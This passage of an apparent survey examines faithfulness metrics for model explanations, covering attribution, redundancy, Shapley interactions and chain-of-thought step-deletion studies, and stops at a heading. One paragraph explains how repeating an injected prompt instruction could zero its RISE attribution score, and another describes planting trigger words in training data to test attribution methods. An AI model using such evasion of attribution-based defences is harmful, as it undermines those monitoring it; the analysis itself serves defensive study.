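They also prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their proof uses a model with four inputs, which could be the words of a short text. The model's output, rescaled to a probability, is 1 for the full text and 0 for the empty text. Removing word 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers the output by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 or 0.05, respectively. Three attribution methods score the words differently, and each method's two highest-scoring words form its rationale.

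| Attribution scores for words 1 to 4 | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 2 and 3 | 0.064 | **0.35** | 0.75 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.30 | **0.95** |

Each explanation wins on one metric, shown in bold. The explanation with perfect infidelity comes last on both of the other metrics.

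Redundancy and dependency account for much of the disagreement between the metrics. Removing word 3 lowers the output by only 0.10 and removing word 4 by only 0.05, but removing both lowers it by 0.95, because each largely makes up for the loss of the other. A test that removes one word at a time can't detect this, so it ranks them as the two least important. Word 1 has the largest effect when removed from the full text, but words 1 and 2 alone produce an output of only 0.05, so they depend heavily on the other words.

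The proof shows that reversals can happen, but not that they are common. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the metrics measure different quantities, so better measurement would not remove the disagreement. If they are right, it is hard to interpret a total like the one Ghasemi Madani and colleagues used, which adds soft sufficiency to soft comprehensiveness.

The argument covers only metrics that compare a model's outputs. Someone who thinks an explanation must match the model's internal computation would reject all of these metrics. Shanklin and colleagues accept that this would be a deeper disagreement about what faithfulness means.

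### What a credit refusal notice can settle

If no metric is right for every use, the choice of metric has to depend on the purpose of the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues apply this idea to a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing which reasons to give in credit refusal notices. The procedure groups related data into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with a reference profile that the bank would approve. It switches the factors one at a time from the reference values to the applicant's, in every possible order, and averages each factor's effect on the risk score. The factors with the largest averages become the stated reasons.

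The choice of reference profile can change the reasons given for a refusal. Suppose a refused applicant has a two-year credit history and has used 80% of the available credit. If the reference is the average for applicants who only just qualify, with a three-year history and 40% use, heavy credit use is the obvious reason. If the reference is an excellent applicant with a 15-year history and 10% use, the short history might rank first.

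Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the approval threshold. A notice has to explain why the bank refused this applicant instead of approving them, and is meant partly to show applicants where they fell short. The regulator's official interpretation gives this choice some support, since one of its example methods compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every variable.

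This case is good but not conclusive. The regulator's other example compares the applicant with all applicants, and the interpretation doesn't require any particular method.

The purpose of the notice doesn't determine how to treat factors that act together. Dividing a joint effect between two factors avoids counting it twice, which makes sense if the "principal reasons" are those with the largest share of responsibility. But it can leave the most useful corrections off the notice, as in the earlier example of a short history combined with heavy credit use. Testing factors one at a time misses redundant ones. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open and ask anyone who uses the procedure to justify their choice.

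### Testing the metrics themselves

Another way to choose a metric is to test it on pairs of explanations where the better one is already known. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan et al., 2022) did this using random attribution scores as the unfaithful explanations. It introduced diagnosticity, the share of pairs in which the metric gives the more faithful explanation the higher score. Later researchers count ties as half, so a metric that scores at random gets 0.5.

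Random text can't serve as an unfaithful written explanation, because it isn't an explanation. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, therefore edit the facts a language model has learned. They change the capital of France to Berlin in one copy of the model and to London in another. Both copies should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. An explanation that mentions Berlin is therefore faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

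They tested metrics for chain-of-thought reasoning, the text a model writes before its answer. Most of these metrics alter that text and measure the change in the probability of the answer. "Filler tokens" replaces all the reasoning with dots, and "early answering" cuts it short. CC-SHAP instead compares the input words that contributed to the answer with those that contributed to the explanation. Each table cell gives the diagnosticity for Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters), then Gemma 2 (9 billion).

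| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.561 / 0.810 | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.682 / 0.585 |
| Early answering | 0.756 / 0.838 | 0.534 / 0.859 | 0.566 / 0.724 | 0.468 / 0.435 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.534 / 0.427 | 0.590 / 0.639 | 0.614 / 0.579 | 0.542 / 0.402 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.556 / 0.525 | 0.535 / 0.430 | 0.425 / 0.385 | 0.448 / 0.525 |
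| CC-SHAP | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.442 / 0.488 |

The filler tokens metric did best overall and was the only one significantly above 0.5 on every task with both models. Many of the others were close to chance. CC-SHAP was nearly perfect on analogies with Gemma and much worse than chance with Qwen, so a good result on one model is weak evidence of a good result on another.

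When Zaman and Srivastava counted only whether the answer changed, instead of measuring probabilities, the score for filler tokens on fact-checking with Qwen fell from 0.828 to 0.500.

Filler tokens' lead is less secure than the table suggests. The main experiment placed the false facts in the prompt and used explanations constructed to match them. When Qwen wrote its own explanations, the metric's diagnosticity on fact-checking was 0.485, and paraphrasing came first overall. With a method that edits the model's weights instead of the prompt, it was 0.498. There was no significant overall difference between constructed and model-written explanations, but these results give little reason to trust filler tokens in ordinary use. Larger versions of Qwen did not consistently improve the metric's diagnosticity, which was 0.218 on analogies with the 72-billion-parameter version.

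The edits may also fail, and then nobody knows which explanation is better. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other. It nearly always did for fact-checking, but less than half the time for analogies, probably because the false facts conflicted with well-known capitals. The results for analogies therefore deserve little weight.

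Redundancy also complicates diagnosticity. For the comment with two insults, we can compare the rationale {A} with a single harmless word. If either insult is enough for the classifier, {A} always ranks higher on sufficiency, but both rationales score 0 on comprehensiveness, and the tie counts as only 0.5. If the classifier needs both insults, {A} always ranks higher on comprehensiveness and the tie is on sufficiency. Each metric's diagnosticity therefore depends on how much redundant and dependent evidence the test texts contain, so a ranking of metrics from film reviews may not hold for sentence pairs.

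Even a metric that reliably prefers the better of two explanations may set too strict a standard for calling one unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, criticise a test that plants a hint in the prompt and labels the model's reasoning unfaithful if the hint affected the answer but the reasoning doesn't mention it. Much of this reasoning counted as faithful under other metrics, more than half of it for some models. They argue that the test treats incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A comprehensiveness of 0 for {A} could lead someone to make the same mistake.

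## Finding redundancy across the whole input

In the comment where either insult is enough, the scores for the rationale {A} imply that the same evidence appears elsewhere, but we can't locate it from the scores or with random ablation. A method has to remove words from the whole text to find insult B.

### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, look for separate pieces of an input that are each enough for the prediction. They call such a piece a sufficient input subset. The user first sets a threshold, such as a probability of 0.9, that counts as reaching the prediction. The search then works as follows:

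1. Start with the whole text. Try masking each remaining word in turn, and mask the one whose loss lowers the probability least. Continue until every word is masked.
2. Restore the words in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the probability reaches the threshold. The restored words are a sufficient subset.
3. Mask that subset for good, and repeat steps 1 and 2 on the rest of the text.
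4. Stop when the rest of the text no longer reaches the threshold.

To mask a word, the method replaces the numbers that represent it with their average over the data.

Under model one (either insult is enough), suppose the search masks A early. B is then essential, so it is the last word masked and the first restored. B alone gives a probability of 0.95, so {B} is the first subset. The next round finds {A}. The eight harmless words give only 0.05, so the search ends with two subsets. Under model two (both insults are needed), the search masks the harmless words first, because losing either insult would lower the probability to 0.05. Restoring one insult doesn't reach the threshold, but restoring both does, so the only subset is {A, B}.

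Carter and colleagues show that this holds more generally. If a model's output is the highest of several separate pattern scores, and each pattern reaches the threshold alone, the search returns one subset per pattern. If the output is the lowest of those scores, the search returns a single subset that combines all the patterns.

Working backwards from the full text helps with dependent evidence. A search that starts from an empty text and adds the most useful word at each step would not favor A or B under model two, because neither has any effect alone.

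The number of subsets also depends on the threshold. In the points-based classifier, one insult gives a probability of 0.95 and two give 0.9999. With a threshold of 0.9, the search returns each insult as its own subset, so the insults look redundant. At 0.99, it returns the pair as one subset, so they look dependent.

The search can also miss evidence. If a classifier needs any two of three insults, the search returns two of them as one subset and then stops, because the third is not enough alone. The result looks like plain dependency and omits an insult that could replace either of the others. Carter and colleagues don't allow subsets to overlap, since the number of overlapping ones could become huge. They prove that masking all the subsets together changes the decision, and infer that the evidence responsible for the decision must lie within them. This inference is slightly too strong,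 because the third insult is also evidence for the decision but lies outside the subsets.

### What the subsets looked like in practice

Carter and colleagues tested the search on beer reviews, DNA sequences and handwritten digits. In one review that praises a beer's smell at length, they found three separate subsets, each enough for a positive aroma prediction.

They also built rationales of the same length from LIME, integrated gradients and the effect of masking single words. These rationales often fell well short of the threshold and had to be much longer than the subsets to reach it. This is expected because the search selects for short texts that reach the threshold and the other methods don't.

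The DNA results are a more independent check. The networks predicted whether a particular protein binds to a stretch of DNA, and biologists already know which patterns many of these proteins bind to. Across 422 datasets, the subsets matched the known patterns more closely than the other methods' rationales did. These comparisons test the quality of each subset, but not whether the search finds the right number of subsets.

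Another experiment compared two networks trained on the same beer reviews. Subsets that were enough for one network were usually not enough for the other. Two phrases may therefore be redundant for one classifier but not for another that does the same task equally well.

Each subset is also an unnatural input, a few words surrounded by averaged-out ones, so it shares the usual weakness of sufficiency tests.

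### Shapley and Banzhaf values

Another approach measures a word's effect many times, with different selections of the other words present, and averages the results. Let v(S) be the sufficiency of a set of words S, so that the empty text has a value of 0 and the full text a value of 1. The two best-known averages come from game theory, where they measure each player's contribution to a team:

- Shapley value of A = the average rise in v when A joins the words before it, over all possible orders of the words
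- Banzhaf value of A = the average rise in v when A joins a set of other words, over all possible sets

Under model one, A raises v by 1 if it comes before B and by 0 if it comes after, and under model two the reverse is true. Each insult has a Shapley value and a Banzhaf value of 0.5 under both models, and every harmless word gets 0. Both averages therefore identify both insults, including the one that the rationale left out, but they don't show whether the insults are interchangeable or work only together.

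The weights that *ContextCite* gives to the sources in a prompt have the same limitation. With enough random ablations and an ordinary linear fit, each source's weight equals its Banzhaf value.

These averages also shrink as the number of copies grows. If any one of *m* sources is enough, each has a Shapley value of 1/*m* but a Banzhaf value of only 1/2^(*m* − 1), because it makes a difference only when all the others are absent. With ten copies, the values are 0.1 and about 0.002.

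Random sampling makes this worse, because an ablation that removes each source with probability ½ removes all ten copies only about once in 1,024 tries. With the 32 ablations that *ContextCite* recommends, there is a 3% chance that at least one removes all ten. Otherwise, the response keeps its support in every ablation, and nothing in the data supports giving any of the ten sources a positive weight. With five copies, the chance that at least one ablation removes them all is 64%.

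*ContextCite* acknowledges that its linear model may fail when many sources contain the same information, and suggests testing the model's predictions on a few held-out ablations. This test could show that the fit is poor, but the held-out ablations would also rarely remove all ten copies, so they wouldn't show that those sources mattered.

In other cases a linear model works well. In one example about Antarctic weather, two of 98 sentences accounted for most of the response, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects. The linear model's predictions were less accurate when the sources were single words, possibly because words depend on each other more than sentences do.

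*ContextCite* fits log-odds instead of probabilities, which also affects whether evidence looks redundant. The log-odds of a probability *p* are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which has no upper or lower limit. For the points-based classifier, the log-odds are the point total, which is −3 with no insults, 3 with one and 9 with two. Each insult adds exactly 6, so a linear model fits perfectly and shows no redundancy, even though the second insult adds only 0.05 to the probability. Log-odds are better for measuring how much support each insult gives, and probabilities are better for predicting how a deletion will change the classifier's confidence.

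### Interaction terms

Interaction scores do distinguish redundancy from dependency. For two words, the formula is:

- Interaction of A and B = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(empty text)

The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 under model one and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 under model two. A negative interaction means the words' evidence overlaps, and a positive one means the words have more effect together than the sum of their separate effects.

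When more than two words are relevant, the interaction of A and B can change if a third word, C, is present. The next table compares the results when C is added to all four terms of the formula.

| Evidence | Shapley value of each word | Banzhaf value of each word | Interaction of A and B without C | Interaction with C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three is enough | 0.33 | 0.25 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
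| All three are needed | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Any two of three are enough | 0.33 | 0.50 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The last column gives the Shapley interaction index, which averages the interaction between A and B over different selections of the other words. The index distinguishes the first two rows, but it averages to zero in the "any two of three" case, as if A and B did not interact. The separate columns show that A and B are both required when C is absent, while either is enough when C is present.

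*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from film reviews: "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give "never" and "fails" positive scores, as if each were praise. An interaction score shows that the praise comes from the two words together.

### The cost of searching

The table shows how many times each method has to run the model on one text. The counts for leave-one-out, backward selection, pairs and subsets follow from the definitions.

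| Method | 10 words | 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| *ContextCite* | 32 | 32 |
| Each word deleted alone and kept alone | 22 | 202 |
| Backward selection, per subset found | 55 | 5,050 |
| Interactions of all pairs, with no other words present | 56 | 5,051 |
| Every possible subset | 1,024 | about 10³⁰ |

Exact Shapley values, Banzhaf values and averaged interactions generally require the number of runs in the last row. This is practical for ten words, but 20 words need about a million runs, and exact calculation becomes infeasible at around that length. Backward selection is still possible for longer texts, but an average film review of 774 words would need about 300,000 runs for each subset. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies Shapley values to whole documents and finds exact calculation feasible only for a small number of documents. It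 also notes that documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap, so treating them as independent is unrealistic.

Backward selection guarantees that no single word can be dropped from the subset it returns, but not that this subset is the shortest sufficient one. Finding the shortest is much harder, as Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*. They call a set of inputs sufficient if the output nearly always stays the same when all the other inputs take random values. No fast algorithm can find the smallest such set for every function, or even guarantee one of roughly the right size, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve (P = NP), which most computer scientists doubt. The proof concerns the worst case, so a particular classifier may be easier.

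Newer methods avoid trying every combination by assuming that only a few interactions matter. SPEX chooses which words to mask using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals. This lets it identify the important interactions among up to about 1,000 words or other input features, compared with about 20 for earlier methods. Its estimate for each group of words keeps the sign that separates redundancy from dependency. In the two-word example, its estimate for the pair would be the interaction term divided by four.

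SPEX still needs about 20,000 runs for 100 features. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces this about tenfold. It runs the language model on randomly masked texts, trains a set of decision trees to predict the outputs, and extracts the interactions from the trees. This works because an interaction among many words usually comes with interactions among smaller groups of the same words. In the paper's tests, more than 80% of the smaller interactions checked were also among the most important ones. The method predicted the language model's outputs on masked texts about 15% to 25% better than a linear model.

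*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) removes an intermediate step and calculates the interaction scores directly from the trees. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) needs very little computation for each new text because it learns once, across many examples, how a model's attention weights relate to the effects of ablation. But it still produces one score per source, which can't show whether two sources are redundant.

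### RISE and repeated context

Prompts for language models often contain the same instruction or fact several times. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose a score called RISE that does not give text more credit for being repeated. They divide the prompt into units, such as instructions, retrieved passages and turns of a conversation, and define:

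- Contribution of a unit = the information it gives about the output when all the other units are already known
- RISE score = the unit's contribution ÷ the sum of all units' contributions

Formally, a unit's contribution is its mutual information with the output, conditional on the other units. It is zero if the unit adds no information about the output beyond what the other units provide.

This definition has a drawback, which Sengupta and colleagues state as a mathematical result. If a unit has an exact copy in the prompt, both score zero. RISE therefore treats redundant evidence the same way as a test that deletes one piece at a time. Under model one, both insults would score zero.

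The paper is inconsistent about how to credit redundant evidence. In an opening example, two people tell a walker to turn left, and the first is supposed to get the credit and the second almost none. Under the paper's own definition, neither would get any. The paper also states that adding a redundant unit leaves the scores of the original units unchanged, but adding an exact copy of a unit lowers the original's score to zero.

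RISE is also proposed as a protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads. With RISE, repeating a malicious instruction would not make it look more important. But an attacker who inserted the instruction twice could lower its score to zero, even if the instruction controlled the output. Averaging over random ablations would work better here, because each copy would keep a positive weight. *ContextCite* ranked the injected instruction as the most influential source in more than 95% of its tests.

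An extension in the paper's appendix scores several units as a group. This would give full credit to {A, B}, but the user has to know in advance which units belong together.

The experiments aren't strong evidence for RISE either. Sengupta and colleagues used GPT-2, a small, old language model, and 20 reading-comprehension questions. They duplicated, reworded and reordered parts of the prompts, then measured how stable each method's ranking of the units was and how much credit it split between duplicates.

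| Method | Stability of ranking (higher is better) | Credit split between duplicates (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| RISE | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Removing units | 0.81 | 0.73 |

RISE split less credit than removing units did, but more than attention did, and its rankings were the least stable. In an appendix breakdown, RISE has a split of only 0.07 under duplication and a stability of 0.74, which is hard to reconcile with the main results. In a further test on 30 examples, RISE and leave-one-out, which removes one unit at a time, had identical averages and standard deviations on both measures, so that test shows no advantage for RISE.

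In one example, leave-one-out gave 92% of the credit to the question, while a simplified version of RISE gave the question almost none. Sengupta and colleagues count this in favour of RISE, since removing the question disrupts the response regardless of the evidence. But an answer normally depends on the question, so a score near zero seems at least as misleading.

### Planting evidence with a known role

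It is easier to judge these methods on a model whose evidence is known. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, create such a model by planting invented words in its training data:

1. Choose a rule, such as "this invented word means the review is negative".
2. Insert the word into copies of real texts, and label each copy by the rule, whatever the rest of the text says.
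3. Train a model on the original texts and the altered copies.
4. Check that the model labels new texts with the planted word almost perfectly, and that a model trained only on the original texts does no better than chance on them.
5. Test whether an attribution method ranks the planted word at the top.

Their BERT models scored at least 99.7% on the planted texts, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. Some popular attribution methods still did badly even with simple rules, and small changes to a method's setup could make a large difference.

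Bastings and colleagues used three rules. In one, a single word decides the label. In another, a word counts only if a second special word is also present. In the third, the order of two words decides the label. Both two-word rules involve dependency, and none of the three involves redundancy.

In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) tested Laya, a small classifier that receives a list of possible answers with each request. They trained it on short requests in Portuguese, in which they planted five invented words: one that decides the answer alone, two that are interchangeable and so form a redundant rule, and two that decide it only together. Laya learned all three rules in each of three training runs, with an accuracy of at least about 97%.

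They then ran Laya on every subset of each test request and calculated the interactions in log-odds. A request of up to eight words takes at most 256 runs. They divided longer requests into eight spans and removed whole spans. The table shows how often the interactions had the pattern the planted rule predicts.

| Planted evidence | Test requests with the expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Two interchangeable words | 100% |
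| One decisive word | 35–38% |
| Two words needed together | 3–6% |

The redundant pair had the expected negative interaction every time. The other two rules did not give the expected results, even though Laya applied them almost perfectly. The single decisive word pushed the probability so close to 1 that the computer's number format could not separate the word's own effect from its interactions with other words. In the jointly needed pair, each word had some effect alone, though much less than the pair's joint effect. Knowing which rule a model has learned is therefore not enough to predict how it will respond to incomplete texts, so Brom and Weigang use only the redundant pair as a known answer.

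With that pair, they compared several methods for labelling evidence as unique, redundant, jointly needed or none of these. They rounded the probabilities to two decimals to imitate Jev, a commercial classifier that returns only rounded values. An F1 score of 1 means the labels are perfect.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 0.901 |
| HEDGE, which looks for interactions between progressively smaller parts of the text | 0.889 |
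| Effect of deleting a word minus its effect alone | 0.773 |
| Exact interaction terms from unrounded probabilities | 0.632 |
| The authors' own Bayesian model | 0.300 |

The exact interaction terms use the simple formula above, which adds words to an empty text. They did much worse than the Shapley index, even though they had the advantage of unrounded probabilities. Averaging over many selections of the other words evidently makes the result more reliable.

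The third method takes only 202 runs for a 100-word text, so it is a sensible first check before a search that needs more. It is much like subtracting a word's sufficiency from its comprehensiveness, which gives −1 for A under model one and +1 under model two. It shows that a word overlaps with something else in the text, but finding the other copy still requires testing pairs or searching for separate subsets.

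Such a check is useful for requests like "me notificar sobre os eventos no meu calendário" ("notify me about the events in my calendar"), one of the real requests in the study. Laya assigned it to a calendar function with a probability of 0.9999, and deleting any single word left the decision unchanged. With eight words, this request is short enough for an exact calculation. In a longer request, two copies of the evidence could fall within the same span. Deleting that span would always remove both, so they would look like a single piece of evidence.

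## Redundant steps in a model's written reasoning

Researchers can also apply deletion tests to chain-of-thought reasoning. A language model's written reasoning is part of the input for its final answer, so they can delete parts of it, usually whole steps, and see whether the answer changes. A step is often a single sentence. Models tend to restate and recheck results, so redundancy affects these tests at least as much as it affects tests on single words.

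### From words to steps

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. Its chains of thought averaged about four sentences. In a test called "early answering", they cut each chain off after every sentence in turn and asked the model for its answer at that point. If the model already gave its final answer, they took the remaining sentences to be post-hoc, meaning written after the conclusion was settled.

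On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time. The model got 96% of the easiest science questions right with or without reasoning, so there was little for the reasoning to change. Lanham and colleagues caution that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, and that reasoning can be unfaithful without being post-hoc.

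In another of their tests, they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. If the answer doesn't change, the test counts the sentence as ignored, but the model may have processed the sentence and corrected the mistake. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) disrupted models' own reasoning at fixed points and found that the models usually recovered, though less well from early disruptions. Expressions of doubt were central to the recovery.

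### What an unchanged answer can mean

Take a made-up problem. A café bakes 12 trays of 4 muffins and 5 single muffins, and the question is how many muffins there are. A model writes:

1. 12 trays of 4 make 48 muffins.
2. With the 5 single muffins, the total is 48 + 5 = 53.
3. Check: 12 × 4 = 48, and 48 + 5 = 53.

Whichever step we delete, the number 53 is still in the text. Steps 2 and 3 are redundant in the same way as two insults that are each enough for a classifier to reach its decision. Step 1 is different because the model worked out a result there and then repeated it in step 2. A deletion test keeps the later steps, so it can't show how much the model relied on step 1 when it wrote them.

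As with deleted passages, an answer that stays the same after a step is deleted may mean that the model never used the step, that the same content remains elsewhere in the text, or that the model can answer from the question alone.

### Deleting one step at a time

In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (May 2026), Zhai, Yan and colleagues deleted single steps from correct solutions by four reasoning models. The table shows how often a deletion changed the answer.

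| Model | School problems (GSM8K) | Competition problems (MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 8% |
| QwQ-32B | 3% | 0.1% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 9% | 0.2% |

Only 205 of the 11,549 deletions, or about 1.8%, changed the answer. Zhai and colleagues conclude that more than 90% of individual steps are dispensable for every model. This holds for steps deleted one at a time, but it doesn't mean a solution could lose 90% of its steps at once. In the muffin example, any one of the three steps can be deleted without changing the answer, but deleting all three leaves no reasoning.

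The end of a solution usually gives the answer away, which also makes the result less surprising. In a separate test, the last 5% of a QwQ-32B solution was always enough to recover the answer, and deleting a step from the middle leaves that ending in place. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the original model or a separate one, GPT-4o-mini, answered from the shortened solutions. If GPT-4o-mini did, the figures describe what the text contains, not what the original model relied on.

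Their main measure cuts steps from the end instead, as in early answering. Depending on the model and dataset, the models could lose between 61% and 93% of their steps on average and still answer correctly. In six of the eight combinations, the first step alone was enough for at least half of the solutions. But they always kept at least the first step, so a problem that the model could solve with no written reasoning also counts as needing one step. The number of steps needed varied widely between solutions. For a problem about seating people in a circle, the first of 141 steps was enough, while a problem about converting between number bases needed all 45.

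This measure shows only whether the model still needs a step to reach the answer. Zhai and colleagues say it doesn't show whether the step was "generated in vain".

They blame the redundancy on training that rewards correct answers regardless of length, and offer a proof that no finite average length is optimal under such a reward. The proof doesn't hold. In their mathematical model, a problem needs K successful advances, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. The proof assumes that a policy can count its successes, so a policy can keep trying until it has K of them and then stop. That policy always solves the problem, in K ÷ p attempts on average. Training without a length penalty may well permit repetition, but the proof doesn't show that it favours it.

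### Step necessity in sixteen models

Basu and Chakraborty, who also devised ICE, ran a similar test on 16 models in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (March 2026). They measured necessity, the share of steps whose removal changes the answer. They also showed the model each step on its own and counted how many were enough to produce the original answer, a measure listed in the table as single-step sufficiency.

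| Model and task | Necessity | Single-step sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, sentiment of film reviews | 0.1% | 98.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5, school maths | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R, school maths | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, school maths | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini, sentiment of film reviews | 88.3% | 1.6% |

They call reasoning "decorative" if it has low necessity and doesn't improve accuracy much, and "scaffolding" if it improves accuracy but no particular step matters. They conclude that most of the models produce decorative reasoning, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks is what makes steps matter.

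Basu and Chakraborty admit that a model with redundant reasoning "would appear decorative even if it genuinely reasons through multiple routes". They try to rule this out with a "redundancy bound". They argue that if a model has *k* independent routes to the answer, removing one step disrupts at most 1/*k* of them, so necessity is at most 1/*k*. GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% would then imply at least 1,000 routes to a simple positive-or-negative judgement, which is absurd.

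The argument fails because necessity measures how often removing a step changes the answer, not how often it disrupts a route. Even with only two routes that are each sufficient, removing a step from one leaves the other intact, so the answer never changes and necessity is zero. The argument also gets its own inequality backwards. If necessity is at most 1/*k* for *k* routes, a necessity of 0.1% means there are at most 1,000 routes, and there could be only two. Redundancy therefore remains a possible explanation for every low score in the study.

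For the sentiment task, a simpler explanation is that the test prompt includes the film review as well as the remaining steps, so a capable model can classify the review without any reasoning. In one example, the review is just "very, very slow", and each of GPT-5.4's five steps is enough on its own to produce the answer "negative". The review alone would presumably be enough too.

The high scores are also suspect. When shown a review and one step of its own reasoning, o4-mini repeated its original answer only 1.6% of the time, whereas guessing between "positive" and "negative" would match about half the time. Most likely, many runs returned no readable answer, which the formula would count as a changed answer. Kimi-K2.5's 3% accuracy on sentiment without reasoning is also far below chance. An earlier error in extracting answers had raised Claude Opus's necessity on news topics to 73%, and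 the corrected figure was 3.5%. These results are therefore not good evidence that reinforcement learning makes reasoning faithful.

Their experiment with artificial texts is more informative. For Claude Opus, necessity was 3% on reviews with a single clue and 35% on reviews with conflicting clues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 8% and 28%. Each model was the same in both conditions, so necessity depends heavily on how the pieces of evidence in a text relate to each other.

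### The True Thinking Score

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, a paper they revised in 2026, avoid part of the problem by testing each step twice. They take the model's answer after its full reasoning as the reference, then do the following for each step:

1. Cut the reasoning off immediately after the step, add "The final result is", and record the probability of the reference answer.
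2. Change each number in the step by a random amount between 1 and 3, up or down, and record how far the probability moves.
3. Change the numbers in all the earlier steps too. With these altered steps in place, compare the original step with its altered version again.
4. Average the sizes of the two effects.

In symbols, with p for the probability of the reference answer:

- Effect with earlier steps intact = p(earlier steps, step) − p(earlier steps, altered step)
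- Effect with earlier steps altered = p(altered earlier steps, step) − p(altered earlier steps, altered step)
- True Thinking Score = (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|) ÷ 2

Zhao and colleagues treat the two effects as measures of necessity and sufficiency. They ignore the signs, so a step that leads the model away from its answer counts as much as one that leads towards it.

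They tested eleven models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters and treated steps that scored 0.005 or less as decorative. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were at or below this threshold. The share was nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B, which had the highest average score. In a smaller model's solutions to harder competition problems, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. High-scoring and low-scoring steps were mixed, though later steps tended to score higher.

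Removing the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron3-Super-120B's steps largely preserved its accuracy on MATH, whereas removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. Removing many steps at once provides better evidence than deleting single steps. If the low-scoring steps had duplicated only one another, removing them all should have reduced accuracy. They could still duplicate steps that remained or facts in the question.

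Zhao and colleagues then trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 solutions shortened this way. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, and its average reasoning length fell from 732 tokens to 488, a reduction of one third. The paper reports this reduction as 66%.

### Scoring a repeated step

Averaging the two effects hides redundancy that they can reveal separately. The calculation below applies the paper's definitions to an idealised model. This model gives the correct answer a probability of 1 if the text contains everything required to derive it, and 0 otherwise. It can't derive the answer from the question alone, and when two statements conflict, it uses the correct one.

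In one solution, a step states the answer and a later step repeats it. In another, two steps each supply one number, and the model needs both.

| Step | Effect, earlier steps intact | Effect, earlier steps altered | True Thinking Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First statement of the answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Its repetition | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| First of two steps needed together | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second of two steps needed together | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
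| A step the model never uses | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Altering the repetition affects the answer only when the first statement is wrong, because the answer then depends entirely on the repetition. When two steps are needed together, altering the second matters only while the earlier number is correct. The repetition and this second step both score 0.5, although losing the repetition would leave the answer intact and losing the second step would not.

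Researchers should therefore report the two effects separately. If they keep the signs, the first effect minus the second is the interaction term between the step and the earlier text, which is −1 for the repetition and +1 for the jointly needed step. Zhao and colleagues already compute both effects and note that they often differ for the same step, so reporting both would require no extra runs.

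The table also shows that an essential step can score 0. When two steps are needed together, the first doesn't give the answer without the second, and the test cuts the reasoning off between them. A capable model may often work out the missing part itself, which would raise the first step's score. Still, this cutoff may be one reason later steps tend to score higher.

The first statement of the answer gets full credit for the same reason. The test never includes later steps, so it can't show that a later repetition would make the first statement unnecessary.

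The repetition's score also depends on how the model handles conflicting statements. If the model always follows the most recent one, altering the repetition changes the answer in both tests, and the score rises from 0.5 to 1. Changing a number in a step can give a different result from deleting it, because only the change creates a contradiction.

### What else can produce a low score

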